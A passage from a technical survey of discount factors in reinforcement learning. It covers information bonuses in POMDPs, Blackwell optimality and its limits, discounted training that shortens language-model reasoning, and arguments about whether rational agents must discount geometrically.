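| 0.9 | 84.1% | 29.6% | 31.8% |

In all three problems, the two one-step rules identify the best action at fewer beliefs as γ rises. Where the rules disagree, they do not determine the best action, though neither is necessarily wrong. When the theorem's conditions on how actions affect states and observations hold, the same rules apply however accurate the sensors are. Where the rules agree, the agent can therefore choose well without calculating the value of its observations.

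Krishnamurthy and Pareek ran 1,000 simulations, each 100 steps long, of an agent that follows the rules where they agree and takes an arbitrary action elsewhere. They then calculated an upper limit on the extra discounted cost of acting this way. In the sensor problem, the limit was between 0.3% and 1.6% when the agent started from a belief on which the rules agreed. When it started from other beliefs, the limit fell from 16.6% at γ = 0.4 to 3.2% at γ = 0.9, because a less patient agent puts most of the weight on its first few decisions, which are the arbitrary ones when it starts from those beliefs.

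The limit can be too loose to be informative. In the 10-state problem with continuous observations, it was 454% at γ = 0.4 for starts outside the region where the rules agree. The calculation compares the agent with an ideal that incurs the lowest possible cost in every state where the rules disagree, which may be impossible for any real policy.

### Rewarding information directly

Some designers give the agent a reward for becoming less uncertain, on top of the reward for its task. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, study a bonus of this kind. They take its size from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. With discounting, the value of an observation that costs c becomes

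$$V(\text{observe},b)=-c+I(b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a V(a,b'_o)\Big]$$

Here I(b) is the expected fall in the belief's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in nats. Cooper and Velasquez argue that the theory fixes the weight on I(b) at 1, so designers need not tune it for each task.

The bonus arrives on the same step as the observation, so a lower γ shrinks the later reward but not the bonus, and information counts for relatively more. Cooper and Velasquez note that discounting therefore makes their agent explore slightly more at early steps, whereas it usually reduces exploration.

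In the tiger problem, the bonus can lead a γ = 0 agent to gather information that it never uses. From an even belief, one listen with 85% reliability gains 0.27 nats. If the penalty for listening were only 0.2 and doing nothing had a reward of 0, the agent would listen once. A second listen would gain only 0.15 nats, less than the penalty, and opening a door would still have an expected reward of −6.5. The agent would therefore do nothing from then on.

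Cooper and Velasquez also derive how large the bonus must be for an agent that looks one observation ahead to observe instead of choosing immediately. In four of the five environments for which they calculate this threshold, including their version of the tiger problem, the agent would observe with no bonus. In these four, the penalty for a wrong choice is larger than the reward for a right one. In the fifth, the penalty and reward are equal, and the bonus made the agent explore too much.

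The bonus helped when the agent had several observation actions, and its advantage grew with the number of these actions and the number of states. In an 8×8 grid world, a planner with the bonus succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a planner that used the same number of steps and only the task reward.

Cooper and Velasquez report that performance was robust at γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.0. All four describe fairly patient agents, with half-lives of at least 6.6 steps. The results support using the same bonus across that range, but the sweep did not include the short horizons at which an undiscounted bonus would distort the agent's choices most.

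## What happens as the discount factor approaches one

In the robot example with two round trips, collecting the mail is the better choice at every γ above about 0.803. Every finite problem in which the agent can see the state has a threshold like this, above which the best choice stops changing. A designer who cares about the long run can then pick any γ above the threshold, and the exact number does not matter. Some problems with a hidden state have no such threshold, so the exact number can matter however close γ is to one.

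### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

The proof looks at how the value of a policy varies with γ. A stationary policy π picks one action in each state, which gives a fixed matrix of transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and a fixed list of rewards $r_\pi$. The values of the states then satisfy a system of linear equations, with the solution

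$$V^{\pi}_{\gamma} = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\, r_\pi$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Cramer's rule for linear equations expresses each value as one polynomial in γ divided by another. For the robot, mail trips are worth more than printer trips by

$$\frac{20\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}-\frac{5\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^{5}}=\frac{5\gamma^4\,(3\gamma^5-1)}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

which is zero only at γ = 0 and at the threshold of about 0.803.

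The difference between any two policies is a ratio of this kind, so it is zero either at every γ or at only finitely many. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary policies, so it also has finitely many critical discount factors. Above the largest of them, no comparison changes sign, so a policy that is optimal at any γ in that range stays optimal as γ approaches 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the same argument divides the whole range of γ into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy.

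Pitera and Stettner study how much of this still holds when the agent is risk-averse in the entropic sense. The optimal discounted policy then usually depends on the time step, so there are infinitely many policies to compare and the proof fails. A weaker result holds if every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. The rule that the optimal discounted policy uses at some fixed step n can be applied at every step, and for γ close enough to 1, this stationary policy is optimal for the risk-adjusted long-run average.

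### Average reward as a limit

The average reward of a policy is its long-run mean reward per step:

$$g^{\pi}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the normalised return, (1−γ) times the discounted return, approaches $g^\pi$ as γ approaches 1. More precisely,

$$V^{\pi}_{\gamma}=\frac{g^{\pi}}{1-\gamma}+h^{\pi}+\text{terms that vanish as }\gamma\to1$$

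The bias $h^\pi$ measures how much reward the policy gains or loses in its early steps compared with earning its average reward from the start.

As γ approaches 1, the average-reward term outgrows the others, so a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward need not be Blackwell optimal. Suppose one policy earns 100 on the first step and another earns 0, and both earn 1 on every later step. Both have an average reward of 1, but the first is worth 100 more at every γ. Rewards over any finite stretch of time don't affect the average, even if a million steps are wasted. Blackwell optimality breaks ties in the average by comparing the bias, and then the smaller terms.

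These ties are a problem for an agent that has to learn the rewards and transitions from samples. Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, give an example with two states. Staying in either state gives a reward of 2, and moving between them gives 3 in one direction and 0 in the other. Staying for ever gives the same average reward in both states, so the one-off reward of 3 should decide where the agent settles. But an agent that estimates the two rewards for staying as 2.1 and 1.96 wrongly concludes that the averages differ. With γ close enough to 1, this error can outweigh the one-off gain. Boone and Tuynman prove that an agent can learn to satisfy a condition somewhat stricter than maximising average reward, but cannot in general learn to maximise the bias as well, let alone become Blackwell optimal.

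### How close to one is close enough

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. For the robot, it is about 0.803. An agent that knew this value could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a slightly higher γ.

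The word "every" matters in this definition. In one of their examples, the agent chooses among three options:

- option 1 is worth 1 at every γ;
- option 2 is worth 6γ − 8γ²;
- option 3 is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Option 2 is best between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, and option 1 is optimal everywhere else. At γ = 3/4, however, option 3 ties with option 1 at a value of exactly 1, so a program that solves the problem at that γ may return option 3, which is worse than option 1 at every higher γ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier authors often overlooked this distinction.

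The threshold is hard to know in advance because it depends on the exact rewards and probabilities. An action that loses 1 now and gains 0.001 on every later step becomes worthwhile only above γ ≈ 0.999. If the gain is one millionth, the threshold is about 0.999999. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that, for any even number of chosen discount factors, there is an MDP with only two policies whose optimal policy switches at exactly those values. So a policy that is optimal over a wide range of γ may still stop being optimal closer to 1.

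The largest critical value of γ has an upper bound below 1 that requires no assumption about the structure of the problem, only that all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. The critical values are roots of polynomials that have whole-number coefficients after multiplication by a suitable number. These polynomials also have a root at γ = 1, and two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together, so there must be a gap between the largest critical value and 1.

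The guaranteed gap is only about 4 × 10^−23 for a problem with two states, probabilities and rewards in multiples of 0.1, and no reward larger than 1 in size. A γ certain to be high enough therefore has an effective horizon of more than 10^22 steps. With ten states, the horizon is about 10^553 steps. The true threshold may be far lower, and Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that the bound can be tightened. Their result is still useful in theory. Writing down such a γ takes a manageable number of digits, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Value iteration would be far too slow at that γ.

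### Shortening a language model's reasoning

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use Blackwell optimality to train language models to solve mathematics problems with fewer words. The model writes out its reasoning in tokens (words or pieces of words), then gives an answer. The state is the text so far, which the model observes. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses have a maximum length, so the discount serves to distinguish between equally accurate policies.

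If a policy answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers contain L reasoning tokens on average, its discounted value for γ near 1 is approximately

$$p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)L\big)$$

As γ approaches 1, accuracy takes priority, and answer length matters only between policies with the same accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy in the class under consideration and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. They also prove that a finite class has a Blackwell discount factor below 1.

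A lower γ can favour a quick answer that is less likely to be correct. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 100 reasoning tokens, and another is right 95% of the time after 300. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.99973, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 3,700 tokens. With a discount factor of 0.999, which is high for many other tasks, the less accurate policy has the higher discounted value.

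In training, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, excluding the final answer. They did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large changes in the model between updates, since a model that shortens its answers too fast can stop reasoning.

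The table compares each model trained with γ = 1 to the same model trained with discounting. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, except for Phi-4.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 → discounted | Mean tokens, γ = 1 → discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
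| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% → 10.7% | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2% → 27.4% | 522 → 437 |
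| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% → 34.8% | 798 → 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy fell in only three of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. The larger accuracy gains deserve some caution. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to one or two more correct answers.

Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial, keeping the value that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training. The results show that such a γ existed for these models, but not that a designer could have calculated it beforehand. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ reliably shortened the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

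The theorem doesn't guarantee that token use will fall, either. If every extra token made a correct answer slightly more likely, the Blackwell-optimal policy would use all the tokens it could. The reductions in the table suggest that many of the tokens these models wrote contributed little to getting the answer right.

### A switch that the agent cannot see

Blackwell's proof requires the number of stationary policies to be finite. A POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs, and so infinitely many stationary policies and critical discount factors. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002), in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, use a very small example to show that these critical values can get arbitrarily close to 1.

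The agent controls a switch that starts off. On each step it can invest or harvest. Investing gives no reward, but if the switch is off, it turns it on with probability 1/2. Harvesting gives a reward of 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. Once on, the switch stays on. The agent never sees the switch or the rewards, so its only evidence about the switch's state is how many times it has invested. After n investments, the switch is on with probability 1 − 2^(−n).

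Harvesting changes neither the switch nor the agent's belief about it. A stationary policy that harvests once will therefore harvest for ever, and the only plans worth comparing are to invest n times and then harvest for good. In normalised form, such a plan is worth

$$\gamma^{n}\left(1-2^{-n}\right)$$

The first investment is worthwhile at any γ above 0, since harvesting would otherwise never pay. One more investment after the first n is worthwhile if γ(1 − 2^(−n−1)) > 1 − 2^(−n), which means

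$$\gamma>\frac{2^{n+1}-2}{2^{n+1}-1}$$

A second investment therefore becomes worthwhile above γ = 2/3, a third above 6/7, a fourth above 14/15 and a fifth above 30/31. The k-th investment is worthwhile if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), exceeds 2^k − 1, so each further investment requires a horizon about twice as long. Each investment delays the harvest by one step but halves the chance that the switch is still off.

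However close γ is to 1, there is a higher threshold above which the optimal policy makes another investment, so no policy is optimal for all γ near 1. Randomising does not help, because a randomised policy is a mixture of fixed plans, and only one fixed plan is optimal at each γ between two thresholds.

| γ | Optimal number of investments | Value of the optimal plan | Value of investing 3 times | Value if the switch were visible |
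|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.818 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 0.989 | 0.872 | 0.998 |

If the agent could see the switch, the optimal policy at every γ would be to invest until the switch turned on and then harvest. The normalised value of this policy is γ/(2−γ), shown in the last column. The discount factor affects the agent's choices in this problem only because the switch is hidden. The agent cannot check whether an investment has worked, so it has to decide how sure to be that the switch is on before it harvests, and that decision depends on how much weight it gives to later rewards.

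### Nearly optimal for every patient agent

As γ approaches 1 in this example, the value of the optimal plan approaches 1, even though the plan itself keeps changing. An agent that invests seven times and then harvests for ever has a 1/128 chance of earning nothing, so the value of its plan is within 0.01 of the best possible for every γ close enough to 1.

Rosenberg and colleagues prove that for every POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, every starting belief and every ε > 0, a single policy has a normalised value within ε of the optimum for all γ sufficiently close to 1. The same policy is also within ε of the best undiscounted average over any sufficiently long fixed number of steps. The best normalised value approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, and the best fixed-length average approaches the same limit as the number of steps grows.

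Their proof builds this policy from the best policies for longer and longer fixed-length problems. A policy with a high average reward over a whole problem may do badly at first. But its average must be high over every stretch that starts at the last moment when its running average was clearly too low. Since rewards are bounded, this moment cannot come too near the end, so the part after it gets longer as the problems do.

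The next step is to join the good parts. There are infinitely many of these problems and the set of possible beliefs is bounded, so infinitely many of the good parts begin from nearly the same belief. A small difference in the starting belief changes a policy's expected average only slightly. The agent can therefore follow the best policy for one problem until its good part begins, then switch to the good part from a much longer problem with little loss in the expected average.

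This produces a sequence of policies that do well over longer and longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues use the sequence to construct a single limiting policy that does well over every sufficiently long period. This policy also does well under discounting when γ is close to 1, because a normalised discounted return is a weighted average of the mean rewards over periods of different fixed lengths, and the long periods get nearly all the weight as γ approaches 1.

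Observations complicate the switch between policies, because the agent cannot predict what its belief will be when it switches. The proof divides the possible beliefs into small cells. The agent finds the cell that contains its belief, randomly picks a belief in that cell that the other policy could have reached, and continues as if it held that belief. The resulting policy is randomised and need not be stationary. In blind problems, where the agent observes nothing, Rosenberg and colleagues prove that a stationary policy without randomisation is enough.

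### Questions left open in 2002

Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether a single policy could be within ε of optimal for every ε > 0 once γ is close enough to 1, where how close depends on ε. In the switch example, one can. Suppose the agent invests on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and harvests on all the others. It invests infinitely often, so its doubt about the switch disappears, but the share of steps it spends investing shrinks to zero. This schedule is worth 0.603 at γ = 0.9, 0.917 at γ = 0.99 and 0.987 at γ = 0.999. It is never quite optimal, but its shortfall at these three values falls from 0.035 to 0.010 and then to 0.002.

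A small change to the example shows that sometimes no policy attains the best long-run average. Suppose that harvesting while the switch is off jams it off permanently. An agent that first harvests after n investments then has a 2^(−n) chance of earning nothing forever, and one that never harvests earns nothing at all. Any given policy therefore falls short of 1 by some fixed amount, although other policies come as close to 1 as desired. Venel and Ziliotto (2015), in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, remark that the best long-run average may be out of reach for any policy, and cite the 2002 paper. This is true of the jamming version but not of the original example, where the spaced-out schedule has a long-run average of exactly 1.

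Venel and Ziliotto prove that the agent does not need to randomise. They also strengthen the earlier guarantee, which concerned only expected averages. A policy can have a high expected average even though its actual average keeps falling to a low level. For example, suppose an agent can choose to earn 0 or 1 on each step. It divides time into blocks, each far longer than all the earlier ones together, and at the start of each block it decides with a small probability to earn 0 until the block ends. At any late date its expected average is close to 1. Yet in almost every run, bad blocks keep occurring, and each one drags the actual average down to nearly 0. Venel and Ziliotto show that, for every ε, there is a policy for which the lowest level the actual average keeps returning to is, in expectation, within ε of the best possible long-run value.

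In *Finite-memory strategies in POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) prove that a policy with finitely many memory states can come within ε of the best long-run average. In a blind problem, such a policy eventually repeats a fixed cycle of actions, and the agent's beliefs also approach a repeating cycle. For blind problems, this answers a third question from 2002, about how beliefs evolve under a nearly optimal policy.

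It is less clear whether a policy that depends only on the belief can always come within ε of optimal. In 2019, Chatterjee and colleagues listed this as known for blind problems and for POMDPs whose transitions mix the states suitably, but not for POMDPs in general.

These results do not depend on the exact form of discounting. *A distance for probability spaces, and long-term values in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) extends the 2002 theorem to other sequences of weights that change little from one step to the next. *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs* (2020) lets the weights depend on the agent's past actions and observations, and shows that one finite-memory policy is within ε of optimal for all sufficiently patient weightings of this kind.

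### What a computer can find out

For any fixed γ below 1, a computer can approximate the optimal value of a POMDP as closely as desired by solving the problem over a long enough finite horizon. The computation always finishes, though it may take a very long time.

No program can always decide whether the best long-run average reward is above x + ε or below x − ε, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. This follows from an earlier undecidability result, which holds even for blind problems. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a program can still confirm that the best average is above x + ε whenever that is the case. The program calculates the average reward of each finite-memory policy in turn until it finds one that proves this, but it searches forever if the best average is below x − ε. It follows that no general formula can limit how much memory a nearly optimal policy needs.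 With such a formula, the program could stop after checking every policy up to that size, and so answer correctly in every case.

The best long-run average is the limit of the best normalised values as γ approaches 1, and a program can approximate each of those values. If it could also calculate a γ at which the normalised value is within ε/2 of the limit, it could answer the question about the average, which is undecidable. So no algorithm can compute, for every POMDP, how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. The bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik is computable, though extremely large, but it applies only when the states are visible.

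One approach is to restrict the class of problems. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average* (2026) studies problems in which a history can reveal the state exactly. Part of its analysis uses a simpler MDP that tracks only which states are possible, not how probable they are. There are finitely many sets of possible states, even when there are infinitely many beliefs.

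The long-run average can also be extremely sensitive to small errors in the model. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a hidden state is permanently "up" or "down", with equal probability. On each step, the agent can guess the state, which earns a reward of 1 if the guess is right, or wait for a signal, which earns nothing. It does not see whether its guesses earn a reward. In the "up" state, two signals are equally likely. In the "down" state, their probabilities are 1/2 − δ and 1/2 + δ. If δ is 0, the signals are useless and the best average is 1/2. If δ is slightly above 0, the best average is 1, because the agent can collect as many signals as it needs before it starts guessing.

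No such jump occurs at a fixed γ. With δ = 0.001, telling the two states apart reliably takes about a million signals, so an agent with γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, does little better than if the signals were useless.

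## Whether a rational agent must discount at a constant rate

A constant γ keeps the sum of rewards finite over an infinite horizon, gives the Bellman equation a single solution and lets the agent ignore the date. These properties make the problem easier to solve, but they don't show that a rational agent must discount this way. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the rule in 1937 and stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, as Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. Later authors have defended the rule by arguing that any other makes an agent abandon its own plans, or that discounting follows from axioms about rational preference.

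### A preference that reverses as time passes

Suppose an agent weights rewards hyperbolically, by 1/(1+t), where t is the delay in weeks, and can choose either a reward of 20 or a reward of 50 three weeks later. The table shows how the agent values each reward at different dates.

| When the agent compares them | Value of the 20 | Value of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before the 20 is due | 0.127 | 0.313 |
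| Four weeks before | 4.00 | 6.25 |
| One week before | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| On the day | 20.0 | 12.5 |

For almost three years the agent plans to wait for the 50. In the last week it changes its plan, although it has learned nothing new. Many people show the same pattern with dollars, as Lattimore and Hutter (2013) report in *General Time Consistent Discounting*.

The agent waits if 20/50, or 0.4, is less than the weight on the later date divided by the weight on the earlier one. Three years ahead, this ratio is 157/160, or 0.98, so the agent plans to wait. On the earlier date itself, the ratio is 1/4, so the agent does not wait. With geometric discounting, the ratio is γ³ at every date because the common factor cancels, so the agent always waits if γ is above 0.737 and never waits if it is lower.

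The argument from consistency has two premises. The consistency premise is that a rational agent never drops a plan merely because time has passed. The delay premise is that the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, so the agent applies the same list of weights at every date. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that only geometric discounting satisfies both premises in every decision problem. With any other list of weights, the agent reverses its plan in at least one problem, though not necessarily in all. For example, a hyperbolic agent choosing between a reward of 100 and a reward of 50 three weeks later prefers the 100 no matter when it compares them.

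### Weights that depend on the agent's age

Lattimore and Hutter drop the delay premise and ask which rules are still consistent. Let $w_k(t)$ be the weight that the agent, deciding at date k, gives to a reward at date t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every problem exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$w_k(t)=\alpha_k\,w_1(t)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

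At each date, the agent's weights must equal its starting weights multiplied by a single positive number. This is enough for consistency, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no choice. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between the weights on two dates changes as the agent gets older, the agent reverses its choice between some pair of rewards whose ratio lies between the old value and the new one, as 20/50 lies between 0.98 and 0.25.

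Strotz's result follows from this condition. If a reward's weight depends only on its delay, it can be written as d(n) for a delay of n steps. One step later, every remaining reward is one step closer, so d(n−1) must equal α times d(n) for every n. Each weight is then the previous one multiplied by 1/α, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α. The derivation does not determine the value of γ.

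Requiring an agent's later weights on rewards to be a positive multiple of its earlier ones excludes γ = 0. An agent with γ = 0 never reverses a strict preference, because it has none about later steps. But at step 2 it starts to care about rewards to which it was indifferent at step 1. Their weight changes from zero to a positive number, which is not a multiple of zero.

Without the delay premise, many other rules are consistent. The designer can assign any positive weights to the dates themselves, as long as the agent keeps using them as it gets older. For example, an agent that gives rewards full weight up to a cutoff date and no weight afterwards is consistent only if the cutoff doesn't move later as time passes.

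Lattimore and Hutter give the example of power discounting, in which a reward at date t has weight $t^{-\beta}$ with β above 1. With β = 2, the weights from date k onwards add up to about k + 1/2 times the weight on date k, so the effective horizon is about 10 steps at date 10 and about 100 steps at date 100. Given a choice between a reward of 1 at date k and a reward of 2 ten steps later, the agent takes the 1 if k is 24 or less and waits if k is 25 or more. The agent already prefers these choices at date 1, so its preferences do not reverse as it becomes more patient.

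A horizon that grows over time can help an agent learn. With a constant γ, an agent choosing among noisy options eventually stops testing one that has done badly, because the discounted benefit of learning more is too small to justify another test. It may therefore settle permanently on a worse option, in which case its expected loss grows in proportion to time. Lattimore and Hutter note that other algorithms keep this growth logarithmic, and that under certain conditions a Bayesian agent with a more farsighted discounting rule can also keep its loss growing more slowly than in proportion to time.

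The drawback is that the agent's choices again depend on the date, so it cannot in general use a stationary policy, and someone has to decide when its clock started. Two power-discounting agents aged 10 and 100, with the same beliefs and options, can disagree about whether to wait for a larger reward. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an artificial agent that sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed. Less time passes for the copy, so if its preferences depend on elapsed time, it may disagree with the original when it returns. Someone who finds such disagreements arbitrary has a reason to accept the delay premise, and with it geometric discounting. But this reason rests on an objection to treating one date as special, which does not follow from consistency alone.

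An agent that discounts geometrically at every step can also be inconsistent if its γ changes between steps. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that will receive either 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 it uses γ = 0.95 and values them at 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 it uses γ = 0.75 and values them at 56.3 and 46.4, so it plans to take the 100 instead.

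| Discounting rule | Same weights by delay at every date | Equal extra delay never changes a choice | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, constant γ | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | yes | no | no |
| Power, by date | no | no | yes |
| Geometric, γ changes with age | no | yes | no |

Any rule with two of these properties also has the other one, so an argument for geometric discounting needs to defend two of them.

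### Whether an inconsistent agent is irrational

Miller and Yampolskiy reject the consistency premise. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it acts to maximise its utility. This definition does not require an agent's preferences on Monday to match its preferences on Tuesday. They argue that one agent can have different preferences at two dates without being irrational, just as two people can disagree without either being irrational.

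They are right about the definition, but a series of choices that each look rational can leave the agent worse off at every date. Suppose the hyperbolic agent is due to receive the 20 in three years. It will pay 0.1 now to exchange it for the 50 that arrives three weeks after that, since the exchange is worth 0.185 to it. When the three years are up, it will pay 5 to change back, since the 20 is then worth 7.5 more to it than the 50. It ends up with the 20 it started with, less the two fees. Hutter's agent with a moving cutoff does even worse, since it never collects a reward.

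In both cases the agent fails to foresee that it will change its mind. An agent that merely plans to wait for the 50 and then takes the 20 has not harmed itself in the same way. It satisfies its later preference instead of its earlier one, and the economists' definition gives no reason to favor either. The consistency premise is therefore convincing as advice to avoid sure losses, but less convincing as a ban on changing preferences.

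An agent that does not foresee that its preferences will reverse follows whatever plan looks best at each date. One that does foresee this can do better, for example by committing itself in advance, as a recovering alcoholic does by pouring the drink away in the morning. Three years ahead, the hyperbolic agent would give up as much as 0.185 immediately to ensure that it later waits for the 50.

Miller and Yampolskiy consider an agent that can rewrite its own preferences. They replace the weight 1/(1+t) on a reward t steps away with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of steps since the change. Suppose each step is a day, and on Monday the agent can plan to take either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. These are worth 8 and 10 on Monday, so it prefers to wait. With the old weights, they are worth 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so it takes the 16. If it changes its weights on Monday, they are still worth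 8 and 10 on Tuesday, and it waits. The change keeps the agent's choices consistent because it fixes a weight for each date, which is the condition for consistency that Lattimore and Hutter proved. The agent keeps the hyperbolic preferences it had on the day of the change and becomes more patient as it ages.

An agent that cannot commit to a plan can predict what it will do later and choose the best action given that. Lattimore and Hutter treat the decision at each date as a move by a different player. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player would gain by deviating at any point, given what the others will do. They prove that one exists under mild conditions.

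Gan and colleagues give an example with three states. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 4, move to the second for no reward, or move to the third for a reward of 4. The only sensible move from the second state is back to the first, with a reward of 10. In the third state, the agent receives a reward of 3 on every step forever. An agent with a constant γ of 0.1 would always stay in the first state, and one with a γ of 0.8 would go back and forth between the first two.

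Now suppose the agent has γ = 0.1 at step 0 and knows it will have γ = 0.8 from step 1 onwards. If it stays, its later self will move to the second state on the next step and earn nothing, which makes staying worth 4.10 by its present weights. Going to the third state is worth 4.33, so the agent goes there, although it would not make this move if γ were constant at either value. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that some equilibrium policies do not maximise the discounted return for any single list of weights.

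Anticipation can lead to more than one equilibrium. In Lattimore and Hutter's version of the moving-cutoff example, the agent can collect 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and so on, and there are exactly two equilibria. In one, it would stop at any odd step, so it collects 1/2 immediately. In the other, it would stop at any even step, so it collects 2/3. Both are better than collecting nothing, but the theory does not determine which one the players will settle on. Equilibria are also hard to compute. With a constant γ, a computer can find an optimal policy for an MDP in polynomial time. When γ changes with age, Gan and colleagues show that even deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action can take exponential time.

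Small inconsistencies do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the loss from repeatedly changing plans, for rewards between 0 and 1 and with the loss measured by the agent's weights at the first date. The loss is at most the total change in the weights from each date to the next, plus a small allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors in a geometric rule therefore do little harm. The bound does not guarantee a small loss for a cutoff two steps ahead, because the weight on step 3 jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the agent reaches step 2.

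### Koopmans's stationarity condition

The argument from axioms derives the discounted sum from preferences. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first such derivation in 1960. Under his stationarity condition, if two streams of outcomes begin with the same outcome, removing that outcome from both and moving everything else one step earlier must not change the agent's preference between them.

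Suppose the agent weights each utility by its delay and adds up the results. If two streams share their first outcome, removing it moves every later outcome one step earlier, so each takes the weight of the step before. This preserves the ranking of every such pair only if it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the weights must be geometric.

Stationarity is a condition on how an agent ranks options at a single date, so it does not by itself prevent the agent from reversing that ranking later. Gan and colleagues describe an agent that satisfies stationarity at every date and still changes its plan.

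Koopmans's condition is also doubtful as a general requirement of rationality. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. If both options start with pizza, the diner may want Chinese food next, but if that shared first meal is removed, the diner wants pizza. This preference is reasonable, and a model can represent it by including the last meal in the state. The condition then has to be restated for an agent whose preferences about the future depend on its state.

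### Pitis's seven axioms

Pitis does this for decision problems with chance and actions. The agent has preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and over lotteries that give each of several prospects with some probability. In a POMDP the belief can serve as the state. Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the date or on earlier history, and adds seven axioms:

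- Asymmetry: if the agent prefers p to q, it does not also prefer q to p.
- Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, it does not prefer p to r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse a preference between them.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then p with a small enough chance of r is still better than q, and r with a small enough chance of p is still worse than q.
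- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies are equally good if they produce the same behaviour from the starting state.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers one policy to another for the time after an action exactly when it would prefer it on facing the lottery over next states that the action produces.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to any other has a utility that approaches that of following the first policy for ever, as n grows.

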